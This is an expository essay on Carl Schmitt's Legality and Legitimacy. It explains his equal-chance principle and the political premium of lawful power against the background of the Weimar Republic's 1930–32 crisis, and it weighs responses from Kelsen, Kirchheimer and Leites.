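# Carl Schmitt on the equal chance to win power and the premium that comes with holding it

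## Germany in 1932 and the book in which the argument appears

Carl Schmitt's *Legality and Legitimacy* is a short book of constitutional theory, published in Germany in August 1932 and in Jeffrey Seitzer's English translation in 2004. Schmitt, a conservative professor of public law, asked why people who lose a vote in parliament should obey the winners. He answered that they have reason to obey only if every party keeps an equal chance, meaning a legally open way to win a majority and govern in its turn. He added that a party in office has more power than the law expressly grants it, a surplus he called a political premium, and that it can use this surplus to keep its rivals out for good. He was writing about the Weimar Republic, the parliamentary democracy that Germans set up after losing the First World War. The republic lasted fourteen years, and Hitler became chancellor less than six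 months after the book came out.

### A parliament that could not form a government

The Weimar constitution of August 1919 divided power between a parliament, the Reichstag, and a president. Men and women over twenty elected both. Parties received Reichstag seats in proportion to their share of the vote, and as a result many parties held seats. The president appointed the chancellor, who headed the government and needed the Reichstag's confidence to stay in office.

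Schmitt's argument depends on a few articles of this constitution. Under Article 68 the Reichstag passed the statutes of the Reich, the German national state, and a simple majority of the votes cast was enough. Under Article 76 it could also amend the constitution if two thirds of its members were present and two thirds of those present agreed, and the text excluded no subject from amendment.

Article 48 let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public safety and order when they were seriously threatened. He could use troops and suspend seven basic rights for this purpose, including personal liberty and the freedoms of speech and assembly. He could also use force against a federal state that failed in its duties to the Reich. The Reichstag could demand the repeal of any such measure, but the drafters had not specified how long one could last. Adair–Toteff (2022) recounts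 in *Kirchheimer and Schmitt on "Legality" and "Legitimacy"* that this gap troubled Otto Kirchheimer, a young jurist and former doctoral student of Schmitt's.

In the republic's first years presidents used Article 48 against uprisings, but in 1930 it became a way of governing. The last cabinet with a parliamentary majority fell in March of that year, when its parties could not agree on unemployment insurance, and President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning to govern without one. Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*, a page in an online chronology, lists the votes that followed that summer. On 16 July the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 against Brüning's plan for covering the budget deficit. The government put a modified version into force anyway, as an emergency decree. Two days later the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag at Brüning's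 urging, and the government issued the measure by decree a second time. A president willing to dissolve parliament could therefore get round its one check on emergency decrees, at least until the next election.

That election, in September 1930, made things worse. The seat numbers below come from the Bundestag's *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*.

| Reichstag election | Nazi seats | Communist seats | All seats | Share of the two together |
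|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 12 | 54 | 491 | 13% |
| September 1930 | 107 | 77 | 577 | 32% |
| July 1932 | 230 | 89 | 608 | 52% |

In 1930 the other parties still held 393 seats, but they ranged from Social Democrats to monarchists. Without the 143 Social Democrats, they had only 250 of the 289 seats needed for a majority. According to Weimarer Republik's *September 1930*, the Social Democrats decided to tolerate Brüning for the time being, staying out of his government but not bringing it down.

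By July 1932 even that arrangement was impossible. The Nazis and the Communists, who wanted to abolish the republic and whose followers fought each other in the streets, held 319 of 608 seats. They would not govern together, and nobody could assemble a majority without one of them. The Nazis alone had more than a third of the seats, enough to block any constitutional amendment under Article 76.

Brüning's cabinet had stepped down in May, and the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, had hardly any support in parliament. In June, according to the chronology of Weimarer Republik, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag again and the government lifted the two-month-old ban on the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force. Hindenburg invoked Article 48 sixty times in 1932, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*.

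A crisis of this kind need not lead lawyers to doubt constitutional government itself. Jacobson and Schlink's *Weimar* contrasts Germany with the United States, where the constitution came before the state and even the southern states that seceded appealed to the constitution to justify themselves. In Germany the state was older than any constitution, and jurists had long seen constitutions as limits on a power that already existed. When the Weimar state faltered, they could seriously ask whether some other principle should hold it together, and Schmitt's book is part of that debate.

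### Legality, legitimacy and the types of state

Legality here means conformity with rules that the authorized body has made by the prescribed procedure, whatever their content. A ruler or a law has legitimacy when people have reason to accept it as rightful. A tax that parliament passes in the correct way is legal even if it is absurd, but it lacks legitimacy if the people who pay it have no reason to accept it as rightful.

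Legality and legitimacy can coincide. The sociologist Max Weber, on whom Schmitt drew, had named legality, tradition and the charisma of a leader as the three grounds on which people accept rule as legitimate. Schmitt thought that in Germany legality was ceasing to provide such a ground. He cited Kirchheimer, who had published an essay with the same title as Schmitt's book earlier in 1932, for the claim that parliamentary democracy had no justification left except its legality. Kirchheimer seems to have meant something narrower. Adair–Toteff reports that Kirchheimer's editor, Hubertus Buchstein, concluded that the remark concerned one particular law and that Schmitt stretched it into a general thesis.

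Schmitt began the book by sorting states according to who has the last word. In a jurisdiction state, judges have it when they decide the case in front of them. In a governmental state, it belongs to a ruler, who governs by personal will and command. In an administrative state, officials act through measures, which they fit to the situation and justify by their usefulness. In the parliamentary legislative state, the type that concerned him most, parliament passes statutes that lay down general rules in advance, and officials and judges apply them. Whoever exercises power there does so "in the name of the law" and never in their own name. Real states mix these elements, and Schmitt asked which one dominates.

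In a legislative state, no ruler's personal authority stands behind an order. Schmitt therefore reasoned, as Ulrich Preuß explains in a chapter of Meierhenrich and Simons (2016), *The Oxford Handbook of Carl Schmitt*, that such a state depends on people's trust that the legislature is just and reasonable. If they have that trust, they can accept as law whatever the current majority decides, without asking whether it is good. But Schmitt thought this possible only in a people alike enough to want essentially the same things, a condition he called homogeneity. In a divided people, he argued, a statute is only what the majority of the moment happens to want, and the minority experiences it as oppression.

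Preuß objects that this account of Weimar "verges on caricature", and he has a point. The constitution never set up a pure legislative state. Its drafters deliberately put an elected president and popular votes alongside parliament, hoping the combination would produce some minimum of unity in a society they knew was divided. Schmitt knew about these additions and made them part of his case, treating them as rival sources of law that were dismantling the legislative state from within.

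### The place of the chapter and the date of the book

The book opens with an introduction on the types of state, followed by Part I, which has two chapters. The first deals with the legislative state's concept of law. The second, "Legality and the Equal Chance for Achieving Political Power" (pages 27 to 36 of the English translation), contains nearly everything that later writers have discussed as equal chance and political premium.

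Part II of the book, from page 39, concerns what Schmitt called the three extraordinary lawgivers, which compete with the ordinary parliamentary majority. The first is the two-thirds majority, which was needed to override the basic rights and duties listed in the second part of the constitution. Schmitt regarded that part as a second constitution at odds with the first. The second lawgiver is the people voting directly, since Article 73 let a tenth of the electorate initiate legislation. The third is the president, whose emergency measures under Article 48 had come to displace statutes altogether.

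The chapter on the equal chance ends the part of the book about how parliamentary rule justifies itself, and the rest is about what had begun to replace it. Schmitt concluded that approval by direct popular vote was the "single last remaining accepted system of justification". Such a vote needs someone to put the question, and he wanted a government with enough authority to choose the right question and the right moment. Preuß takes this to mean the dictatorship of the president.

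Schmitt placed a note at the front of the book saying he had finished it on 10 July 1932. Ten days later Hindenburg used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, the largest of the German states, and put Papen in charge of it. In October Schmitt defended that act in court as counsel for the Reich. Since the book reached readers only in mid-August, they could easily have taken its pages on emergency powers for a defence of the removal, written afterwards. The note counters that reading, and Adair–Toteff suspects that Schmitt added it out of caution. Yet the early date does not make the book innocent, since a plan for such measures would also have been written beforehand. Preuß thinks one can read the book as a "juristic blueprint" for turning the Weimar constitution into an authoritarian one.

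On that date the July election was still three weeks away, so Schmitt could not have known that the Nazis would win 230 seats, though the party had already come first in several state elections that April.

### Schmitt and the dispute over his aims

Schmitt (1888–1985) made his reputation in the 1920s as a critic of liberalism and parliamentary government. In 1928 he left a chair in Bonn for one at the commercial college in Berlin. Wildt (2016) attributes the move to political ambition, arguing that Schmitt wanted to advise those in power and had to be in the capital to do so. He did advise the presidential governments, though historians still argue about what his advice amounted to and which chancellor he really favoured.

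Schmitt had not supported the Nazis before Hitler took office, but he joined the party in May 1933 and rose quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* describes how he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence, with more enthusiasm than anyone required of him. Rivals who thought him a careerist pushed him out of his position of power in 1936. After the war the Allies detained and questioned him but did not try him. He never held an academic post again and never showed remorse.

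Scholars have argued for decades about what Schmitt was trying to do in the summer of 1932. In an afterword of 1958, he called the book "a despairing attempt to safeguard the last hope of the Weimar Constitution". By the last hope he meant the presidential system. His account has some support, since it was Hindenburg, not a parliamentary majority, who refused to hand the government to Hitler in August 1932. Joseph Bendersky, George Schwab and Ellen Kennedy, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among his sympathetic readers, hold that Schmitt's analysis of what a liberal constitution needs in order to work can be separated from what he did after 1933. David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman, however, see continuity between his ideas about law and democracy and fascist ideology.

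Preuß calls the afterword "self-apologetic, at least self-delusive", and his best evidence comes from before the crisis. In a 1928 article, when the republic was fairly stable, Schmitt already wrote that parliament would only sharpen the divisions among Germans and that the country needed a solution outside the usual democratic methods. In November 1932 he told industrialists that the constitution had "outrageous constructional defects" and that he expected reform to come from the president's dictatorial powers. These statements are hard to reconcile with a wish to restore parliamentary government after the emergency.

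Part of the dispute is over what "constitution" means. In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), Schmitt distinguished the constitution proper, which he took to be a people's basic decision about the form of its political existence, from the individual articles of the text, which he called mere constitutional laws. Someone who accepts this distinction can set aside many articles and still sincerely claim to be protecting the constitution. The evidence from 1928 strongly suggests that Schmitt did not want to save parliamentary democracy, but it does not show that he wanted Hitler. A strong president who kept both parliament and the Nazis in check would have been consistent with most of what he wrote that year.

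In the chapter on the equal chance, Schmitt carefully set out the principle by which he thought parliamentary rule had to justify itself, but he expected parliamentary rule to fail it. Some of his readers have since valued the principle more than he did.

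## What the equal-chance principle requires

Schmitt scatters his argument for the equal chance across a few pages of the chapter and mixes it with polemic, but the argument itself is a short chain of premises.

### The argument step by step

1. In a parliamentary legislative state, law is whatever the majority enacts by the prescribed procedure, whatever its content.
2. A simple majority is enough. If 51 people out of 100 vote for a law, the other 49 must obey it, and this holds for every subject on which the majority may legislate.
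3. The 49 have no right to resist. The majority's acts are legal by definition, so nobody can accuse it of ruling unlawfully.
4. Obedience on these terms is only submission to superior force, unless the 49 have some reason to accept the result as rightful.
5. Among people who want essentially the same things they would have such a reason, because the vote would only bring out what everyone wanted anyway. A divided people lacks it.
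6. The content of the laws cannot supply the reason, because the system takes no position on content.
7. That leaves the procedure, and it gives the 49 a reason to obey only if they can use it in their turn and become the 51.

So the losing 49 have reason to obey only if every party keeps a legal way to win a majority. This conclusion depends on steps 5 and 6, which rule out the other reasons a loser might have to obey.

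Schmitt's contemporaries on the left would have accepted the first steps of his argument. Kirchheimer wrote in his own 1932 essay that whatever the current majority decides is law for the whole people, and that legitimacy and legality coincide in parliamentary democracy. De Miguel Bárcena (2023) quotes the passage in *Lo legal y lo legítimo*, a study of the two men.

Medieval and early modern writers recognized the right of resistance in step 3 against two kinds of tyrant, those who had seized power without title and those who held it lawfully but used it unjustly. Schmitt pointed out that a parliamentary majority can be neither, because its 51 votes give it title and whatever it then does is law, in a system with no higher standard by which a law could be unjust. *Retrospectivity at Nuremberg* (Twist, 2012) quotes his verdict that such a system gets rid of injustice only by sleight of hand,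 "by no longer calling injustice injustice and a tyrant tyrant".

Kirchheimer also thought that the right of resistance had lapsed, but in his account citizens gained something in return. According to de Miguel Bárcena, he held that the right became pointless because courts could now review what the administration did. Schmitt's minority of 49 percent gains no such protection, since a judge in a legislative state applies the statute that the 51 percent have passed.

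### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Suppose that 100 citizens vote on a heavy tax on land. The 51 in favour win, and the 49 against, mostly landowners, have to pay. If everyone votes again later on the same terms, the losing side can repeal the tax by persuading two people. Paying it in the meantime is more than giving in to force, because they are following a rule that the other side will have to follow when it loses.

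Now the 51 pass another law barring the landowners' party from elections. They use the same procedure and majority, so by step 1 this law is as valid as the tax. The landowners are still only two votes short, but persuading people no longer helps them. They have also lost their reason for paying the land tax, although the tax itself has not changed.

The equal-chance principle requires only that the majority leave the minority a lawful way to replace it. Within that limit, 51 percent may tax, prohibit and nationalise as they please. Schmitt called this requirement the "justice principle of this type of legality" (Adair-Toteff's translation). He meant that a system otherwise indifferent to the content of its laws still requires this one piece of substantive justice.

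Schmitt's argument from the equal chance to win power works best for laws that a later majority can repeal. But a majority could also deport the landowners or hand a province to a neighbouring state, and no later majority could undo that. The prospect of winning next time is little comfort to a minority facing an irreversible decision, and his argument gives it no other protection.

The permanent minority is a harder case. If 51 citizens speak one language, 49 speak another, and everyone votes for their own group's party, the 49 lose every election, even when both parties are legal, every ballot counts the same and the count is honest. Northern Ireland came fairly close to this. Unionists won every election to its parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended it in 1972, though they also changed the voting system during that period.

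If an equal chance means a legally open way to a majority, the 49 have one, since no law bars them from power. But if nobody expects them ever to win a majority, it is hard to see why having a legal way to one should turn their submission into acceptance. Schmitt's argument does not imply that it would. It makes the equal chance a necessary condition for rightful majority rule and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

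The political scientist Adam Przeworski makes a related argument that depends on losers having a real prospect of winning, not just a lawful one. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who valued democracy as the only system in which citizens can remove a government without bloodshed. Przeworski argues that losers put up with defeat because they may win later and because fighting would harm them. He is explaining how people behave, whereas Schmitt asked whether the losers have reason to regard the law as rightful, and his answer mentions only a lawful prospect. Permanent losers might well conclude that they have no reason to put up with defeat or to regard the law as rightful.

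How badly off they are depends on whether the same people lose every vote. If three issues each split the citizens 51 to 49 along the same line, 49 per cent lose all three. If the splits are independent, only about 12 per cent do (0.49 × 0.49 × 0.49), and with ten issues fewer than one person in a thousand loses every vote. Citizens can therefore disagree on every issue without the same people always losing, provided the issues divide them along different lines. Step 5 does not account for this possibility.

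### What is equal, and between whom

Schmitt, as quoted by Twist, wrote that the principle requires an "unconditional equal chance for all conceivable opinions, tendencies and movements" to achieve a majority. He used "unconditional" to mean that a party's aims make no difference, even if it aims to abolish the equal chance. The principle must also hold after each election, because the people who have just lost are the ones who need it.

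In the phrase "equal chance," Schmitt meant opportunity. German has native words for this, but he used the borrowed word *Chance* and remarked that Max Weber often used it too. Adair-Toteff notes that Weber sometimes meant risk and sometimes opportunity. In Weber's best-known definitions, the word is closer to probability. He defines domination, for instance, as the chance that people will obey a given command. Schmitt associated the word with the liberal age of free competition, when results depended partly on rules and partly on luck.

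It would be absurd for the principle to require that every party be equally likely to win power. A monarchist party with 2 per cent support is less likely to win than a party with 40 per cent, and no electoral law could make their odds equal without ignoring the voters.

The equal chance can be confused with equal suffrage, which gives each voter one vote of the same weight. A one-party state can grant equal suffrage in full, since every adult may cast one vote for the only list on offer. The equal chance applies to parties, and it requires that voters have more than one to choose from. It still presupposes something close to equal suffrage. If the law gave each landowner three votes, a party that landowners opposed would have to persuade far more people to reach a majority of the ballots.

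It is less clear whether the principle covers money and airtime. A party with a tenth of its rival's budget can still lawfully win a majority, so the principle as Schmitt stated it does not require equal funds. But if a government owned every radio station and let only its own ministers speak, its opponents could still lawfully win a majority, though hardly anyone would hear of them. German courts later developed a stricter rule for parties, under a similar name, that does cover broadcasting time.

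People usually speak of equality of opportunity for jobs or university places, where individuals compete and the ablest should win. An election is not meant to identify the ablest candidate. Its winners also make the law for the losers, including the law for the next election, whereas an applicant who is hired gains no authority over those who were rejected.

### Majority rule among people who are alike

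Schmitt regarded the equal chance as a substitute for homogeneity. In his view, deciding by simple majority is "sensible and tolerable" when one can presuppose that the whole people is substantially alike. A vote among such people reveals what they all want at bottom, so it does not really overrule those who voted the other way, who were mistaken about what they wanted. Rousseau had said much the same of the general will in *The Social Contract*. A homogeneous people has no permanent minority, because the winners and losers of a vote want the same thing.

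So Schmitt could have welcomed the case of the two language groups, an apparent objection to the equal chance, as evidence that the substitute fails where people are no longer alike.

Schmitt never made clear how alike citizens must be, or in what respect. Bockenforde, a constitutional lawyer who later sat on West Germany's constitutional court, gives a mild reading in *The Concept of the Political*. He speaks of "relative homogeneity", meaning enough common ground to keep domestic quarrels from becoming a conflict between friends and enemies. A democracy with sharply opposed parties could meet that condition. Günther (2021), in *Legalität als Waffe*, gives a more severe reading, in which the people has to appear as something natural and almost sacred that exists before any law, with no room for plurality. Schmitt's texts allow both readings. Their vagueness also left room for him to define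 the likeness as racial in a 1933 pamphlet for the new regime.

Schmitt's history is also doubtful. He contrasted the divided Germany of 1932 with the nineteenth century, when, he claimed, national unity had kept relations between majority and minority peaceful. De Miguel Bárcena observes that Spain's turbulent constitutional history in that century does not fit this account.

### Kelsen's defence of the majority

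Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist and Schmitt's most prominent opponent, had defended majority rule in *On the Essence and Value of Democracy* (second edition, 1929) without assuming that people want the same things. He started from freedom. Nobody likes to obey someone else's will, but people who live together need binding rules. A person can still count as free under rules that he or she agrees with. Requiring unanimity when a group first adopts its rules would keep everyone free in this sense. But people later change their minds, and if changing a rule also requires unanimity, one person can hold everyone else to a rule that they have all come to reject.

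The effect of different thresholds is easy to count for 100 voters:

| Votes needed to change a law | Largest group that may want a change and fail to get it | Largest group that a change can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 49 |
| 67 | 66 | 33 |
| 100 | 99 | 0 |

With a threshold of 51, at most 50 people live under a law that they reject. A higher threshold raises that maximum, and with a lower one two contradictory laws could both pass. Kelsen concluded that the simple majority comes closest to the ideal of freedom, because it leaves as few people as possible at odds with the law.

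Kelsen's argument answers step 7, in which the prospect of winning is the only reason the procedure can give the losers to accept defeat. Kelsen argued that they can also accept it because any other rule might leave even more people unfree. This argument works in a divided people, so it also makes likeness unnecessary. It is less convincing for a permanent minority. The table adds up everyone's freedom, and the 49 speakers of the smaller language would have to accept that their own lack of freedom leaves more for others. This may persuade someone who cares about freedom in general, but it probably won't persuade a person who has lost ten elections in a row.

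Kelsen's argument still requires the equal chance, because he counts what people want now, and that can change. Suppose that the 51 pass the land tax and ban the landowners' party, and that ten of them later change their minds. Then 59 people live under a tax that only 41 support, and they have no lawful party through which to repeal it. Preventing a minority from becoming the majority therefore defeats Kelsen's purpose as well as Schmitt's. Kelsen arrived at much the same requirement as Schmitt, though from premises that Schmitt rejected. He held that majority rule by its nature presupposes a minority, and that a democracy recognises this minority politically and protects it through basic rights and proportional representation.

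He conceded a little on homogeneity, though he required far less of it than Schmitt did. He wrote that majority and minority must be able to understand each other, and that for this they need a relatively homogeneous culture and above all a common language. For that reason, he wanted national minorities to run their own cultural affairs. This is also a practical answer to the problem of the two language groups, because the majority would no longer decide the questions on which the smaller group would always be outvoted.

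### The reply of Kirchheimer and Leites

Kirchheimer answered Schmitt, his former teacher, in a long 1933 review written with Nathan Leites, then a student in Berlin. They relied openly on Kelsen. They objected that Schmitt had based democracy on equality alone and had forgotten freedom. As Adair–Toteff explains, they distinguished freedom from the state, such as the freedom to own property or practise a religion, from freedom within it, which includes a free press, free opinion and free association. Democracy is especially tied to these political freedoms, because people cannot form a political will without them.

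This counts against step 1. If the 49 may not publish, meet or organise, a vote no longer shows what people want, and the winners cannot appeal to it. Law in a democracy therefore cannot be simply whatever the 51 enact, because some laws they could enact would destroy the basis of their own authority. Kirchheimer and Leites thought that even the power to amend the constitution could have limits of this sort. According to de Miguel Bárcena, they would have protected such matters as universal, secret and proportional suffrage, fixed parliamentary terms, and the rule that 51 per cent of the votes in parliament decide. They added the individual rights that people need to take part. Schmitt never gave such a concrete account of what the equal chance requires.

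Their objection to homogeneity applies to step 5. Borrowing from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, they treated the idea of a socially homogeneous people as ideology. Germany consisted of several classes with conflicting interests, and the Weimar constitution was meant to bring these conflicts into parliament. They cited a minister, who was not a radical, who had called the German Reich the freest state because it was the most tolerant of differences of opinion. They also pointed to 1925 to 1929, when a divided Germany had coped with its crises under a parliamentary constitution.

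Five fairly good years are modest evidence, and the review appeared just as the republic was ending. De Miguel Bárcena considers this timing a great historical refutation of the review's thesis. That seems too quick, because the republic's fall fits other explanations as well as Schmitt's account of divided peoples. John McCormick, who introduced the English translation of Schmitt's book and whom Twist quotes, puts more weight on authoritarian elites who exploited the weaknesses of a constitutional democracy. If he is right, the lack of likeness among ordinary Germans explains much less.

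Kirchheimer and Leites also complained that Schmitt had not properly defined the equal chance and shifted between two meanings. In Adair-Toteff's account, the formal meaning is that all voters may vote for the candidate they prefer, and the material meaning concerns how likely a party is to reach a majority. A democracy can guarantee the formal chance and refrain from hindering the formation of opinion, but it cannot guarantee the material chance by law. Two parties that share 49 per cent of the vote and are hostile to each other will not defeat a united majority, even though nobody has wronged them. Kirchheimer and Leites admitted that property also affects a party's prospects. They called fully realising the equal chance utopian and saw the struggle for it as political as much as legal.

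They were right that no law can equalise the odds, and anyone who expects the principle to do so will always find that democracy falls short. But their formal meaning is too thin if it covers only the act of voting. The residents of a one-party state can all vote, even though their preferred candidate is not on the ballot. A legally open way to a majority therefore requires more than an equal vote, though it does not require equal odds. The shift in meaning they noticed matters most for the political premium, because the advantages of holding office can lower a rival's odds without changing its formal rights.

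Kirchheimer and Leites's best point may be their reply to Schmitt's concern about the 49 people in 100 who must obey the other 51. They argued that under the authoritarian government Schmitt preferred, the 51 would have to obey as well, and they asked who would guard the guards. This reply doesn't refute any of the seven steps in Schmitt's argument. It shows that even if the argument is sound, it does not favour his solution, which would have to be justified to all 100.

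Scholars disagree about whether Kirchheimer was also arguing against his own earlier views. In 1930 he had used the phrase "social homogeneity", which Adair–Toteff thinks echoes Schmitt. Bavaj reviews the dispute in *Otto Kirchheimers Parlamentarismuskritik in der Weimarer Republik*. Ellen Kennedy holds that the young Kirchheimer rejected Weimar democracy in favour of a homogeneous society and direct democracy. Alfons Söllner answers that Kirchheimer never equated democracy with homogeneity and wanted to turn a merely formal democracy into a social one. Buchstein goes further in *Enduring Enmity* (2024) and rejects the idea that the two men had a friendly relationship as teacher and pupil. If Kennedy is right, the 1933 reply also applies to a left-wing version of homogeneity, the hope that majority voting will work properly once classes disappear.

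### The separate complaint about Article 76

The argument so far concerns simple majorities and ordinary statutes. Schmitt developed a separate complaint, about the two-thirds majority in Article 76, in the book's next chapter, on the "second constitution". Many accounts conflate the two arguments. Twist, for example, describes the equal chance as "implicit within Article 76" and treats it as the chance the article gave everyone, including the constitution's enemies, to amend the constitution.

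The complaint about Article 76 has two parts. The first is that a large enough majority could lawfully replace the republic with a monarchy or a dictatorship. The second is about the two-thirds threshold. Schmitt saw no principle of justice behind it, only a bigger count, and he objected that a momentary two thirds could bind people long after it had ceased to exist. Suppose that 67 of the 100 citizens write into the constitution that the land tax may never exceed 1 per cent. Ten years later, 60 of the 100 want a higher rate. They can form the government but cannot raise the tax, so the other 40 get their way. Kirchheimer defended the high threshold because he thought it made the constitution more stable and more legitimate.

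The two complaints are related here because an entrenched rule weakens the equal chance. The equal chance lets the losers hope that 51 votes will be enough next time, and an entrenched rule takes away part of that hope by raising the number they need. If 67 citizens entrench a ban on a party, they use Article 76 to violate the equal chance.

But either problem can occur without the other. In Britain, a simple majority in parliament can change any law, including constitutional laws, so no two-thirds majority can bind its successors. Yet 51 percent could still shut out the other 49 percent, so the question of the equal chance arises in full. A constitution might also forbid certain amendments altogether. That would meet much of Schmitt's complaint about Article 76, but a simple majority could still hamper its rivals through ordinary statutes or the way its officials apply them.

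Schmitt himself encouraged the confusion. In his pages on Article 76, he wrote that under the prevailing reading any goal, however hostile to the state, must keep its "chance" of lawful success. In the 1958 afterword, as Twist notes, he said the book's core thesis was that one can deny a party's legality only where the power to amend the constitution has limits. This emphasis was convenient by then, because West Germany's 1949 constitution had placed certain principles beyond amendment, and a book about the limits of amendment made him look like a forerunner.

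## The political premium on lawful possession of power

A party that wins an election takes charge of the police, the ministries and the treasury. Schmitt wrote of a majority that lawfully holds the means of state power, "It is no longer a party; it is the state itself." In his account, such a majority has its statutory powers and also an "additional political surplus" that comes from merely possessing power. His word for surplus, *Mehrwert*, is the one Marx used for surplus value. He also called this surplus a premium, meaning a bonus for winning.

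In a 1968 letter, Schmitt called the political premium on lawful possession of power the most important legal insight of his whole book. Sebastian Huhnholz quotes the letter in a chapter of *Legalität ohne Legitimität?* (Voigt 2015).

Schmitt goes too far in calling the majority "the state itself." The premium belongs to whoever lawfully holds executive office. Ministers, not the parliamentary majority, command the police, and they work with judges and civil servants whom earlier governments appointed. A government can also enjoy the premium without a majority. Brüning and Papen had none in 1932, yet officials carried out their orders. In a parliamentary system the majority usually chooses the government, which is probably why Schmitt treated the two as the same.

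Huhnholz stresses the role of luck. Voters may choose a party for its housing policy, and it then happens to be in office when a riot or a bank failure calls for quick decisions. Ministers and their supporters in parliament can act together on a matter that nobody raised at the election. If the crisis had come a year later, another party would have had the same freedom to act.

### The three parts

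According to Schmitt, the premium always has three parts. One is the power to apply open-ended legal terms, such as "public security and order", "danger" or "necessary measures". Suppose a statute lets the police forbid any assembly that endangers public order. Its drafters could not list every dangerous assembly in advance, so a police chief has to decide whether 5,000 people marching past a rival party's office are a danger. Two honest police chiefs might decide differently, and the opposition may have its own view, but only the government can turn its view into an order.

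The second part of the premium is the presumption of legality. Open-ended terms produce many doubtful cases, in which people treat the government's act as lawful until someone shows that it is not. A judge who was not at the scene may hesitate to overrule the police chief's estimate of the danger. The presumption probably matters more outside the courtroom, because constables, printers and hall owners rarely study the statute before they comply. The marchers get no such benefit of the doubt, though their legal case may be equally good.

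The remaining part of the premium is that orders can be enforced immediately. The police can carry out a doubtful order at once, even if it can be challenged in court or a challenge is already pending.

The presumption determines who loses if doubt remains at the end of the case, while immediate enforceability determines who gets their way until then. Summaries of Schmitt often merge the two, but a legal system can have either without the other. It might require people to pay a disputed tax at once but make the tax office prove in court that the assessment was right. Or it might let a lawsuit halt road construction but require the judge to accept the planners' view unless it is plainly unreasonable.

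After the war Schmitt made a much stronger claim about how legality influences officials. In 1947 Robert Kempner, a prosecutor at Nuremberg, asked him why the state secretaries, the most senior civil servants, had followed Hitler. As Günther recounts, Schmitt answered that the main reason was legality, which in a modern bureaucracy meant making and enforcing rules effectively without asking whether they were right. On this account, officials apply the presumption of legality to almost anything that reaches them in due form.

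Günther regards the answer as an excuse, and it suited a man who had served the same regime. It also fits the facts badly, because many German judges and civil servants of the time rejected the doctrine that valid law is whatever the authorized body enacts. They can hardly have obeyed only because they believed in it, and some of them shared the regime's aims. The premium does not depend on this explanation, however, since it is enough that most officials carry out most doubtful orders while the doubt lasts.

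Schmitt added that the premium is fairly calculable in calm times and quite incalculable in abnormal ones. In a quiet year, everyone knows roughly what the police will treat as a danger, because the police have treated similar events alike. When there is fighting in the streets, precedents help little, and the police might treat almost any gathering as a danger.

### A rally banned ten days before an election

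To see what each part contributes, suppose the opposition plans a large rally a week before a close election and the police ban it.

| Day | What happens | Part of the premium at work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days before the election | The police chief bans the rally as a danger to public order | Applying an open-ended term |
| 9 days before | The organisers sue, but the bus company and the loudspeaker firm cancel | Presumption of legality |
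| 7 days before | Police close the square, although the case is pending | Immediate enforceability |
| Election day | The government wins by 50,200 votes to 49,800 | |
| 11 days after | The court finds that there was no danger and annuls the ban | |

If the statute had allowed a ban only where the organisers handed out weapons, the police chief would have had no ground for one. Under the vaguer wording, the chief needed only an opinion about what might happen.

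Without the presumption, the police would have had to establish the danger before anyone treated the ban as binding, and the bus company would have had no reason to cancel. The court eventually ruled against the government, but by then the presumption had already affected people who had to decide within a day whether to take a risk.

The court ruled three weeks after the ban, which is fast for a court but was eleven days too late. If the lawsuit had suspended the ban, the rally would have taken place while the judges were still considering the case. The delay was so damaging because the ban was immediately enforceable.

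The organisers now have a judgment that they were right, and perhaps their legal costs, but a rally held after the election cannot replace the one that was banned. The election result also stands. A court might order a new vote if it could tell that the ban had changed the result, but here it could not, because nobody can find out how many people the rally would have persuaded to switch from the government to the opposition. If 250 had switched, the opposition would have won by 50,050 to 49,950, but if only 50 had, the government would still have won.

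The judgment may help whoever wants to hold a rally before the next election, since the police chief will find it harder to justify another ban on the same grounds. Meanwhile, the government that won this election governs for the full term.

A government can gain this advantage without acting in bad faith. The police chief may have sincerely feared a riot, and the effect on the election would have been the same. A ban can also backfire by attracting attention and sympathy, and a clumsy government may lose more votes by banning a rally than by allowing it.

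### The ban on the SA in 1932

A much larger case arose in the Weimar Republic's last spring. On 13 April 1932, three days after winning re-election, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that dissolved the Nazis' SA, which had roughly 400,000 men, and the smaller SS. Wilhelm Groener, minister of both defence and the interior, had pressed for the ban, as had several state governments alarmed by signs that the SA was preparing for a coup. Police closed the SA's offices and hostels. Eleven days after the decree, most Germans voted in state elections.

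Papen's cabinet lifted the ban in mid-June, about nine weeks after it began and six weeks before the Reichstag election. Hitler had made this a condition of tolerating the new government.

The cabinet had changed in those nine weeks, and with it the government's judgement of what public safety required. The SA had not become peaceful, Hindenburg was still president, and the wording of Article 48 was the same in June as in April. Brüning and Groener had seen the SA as a threat to the state, but Papen needed Hitler's goodwill, and his government decided to tolerate the SA.

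The second choice in the decree was to leave out the Reichsbanner, a republican paramilitary league close to the Social Democrats, which remained legal. Within days Hindenburg sent Groener a letter, which he let the press publish, asking whether similar organisations should also be banned. Groener thought not, because the Reichsbanner supported the constitution. His reason was respectable, but a different minister could have read the same words as covering every private army or none.

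The other two parts of the premium also mattered. Police acted on the decree at once, and no court set it aside. The SA's leaders told their men to comply but kept them together informally. Whether or not a court would eventually have upheld the ban, it limited what the SA could openly do during an election campaign.

The SA was violent, and by breaking up its opponents' meetings it damaged their equal chance far more than a few police orders did. Street fighting grew sharply worse after the ban ended. Nor did the ban keep Nazi voters at home, since the party came first in Prussia that April with 162 of 423 seats. It would therefore be wrong to treat the ban as a trick to win elections. Two governments applied the same open-ended term to the same organisation with opposite results, so the case is good evidence that applying such a term is a real power, but it does little to show that this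 power decides elections.

### Other advantages of holding office

The SA decree rested on Article 48, an express emergency power, and such powers are not themselves part of the premium. The constitution authorized the president to suspend the basic rights listed in the article, and the text stated the limits of that authority. The premium lay in deciding whether public safety was seriously threatened, because the text left that judgment to the person who wanted to use the power.

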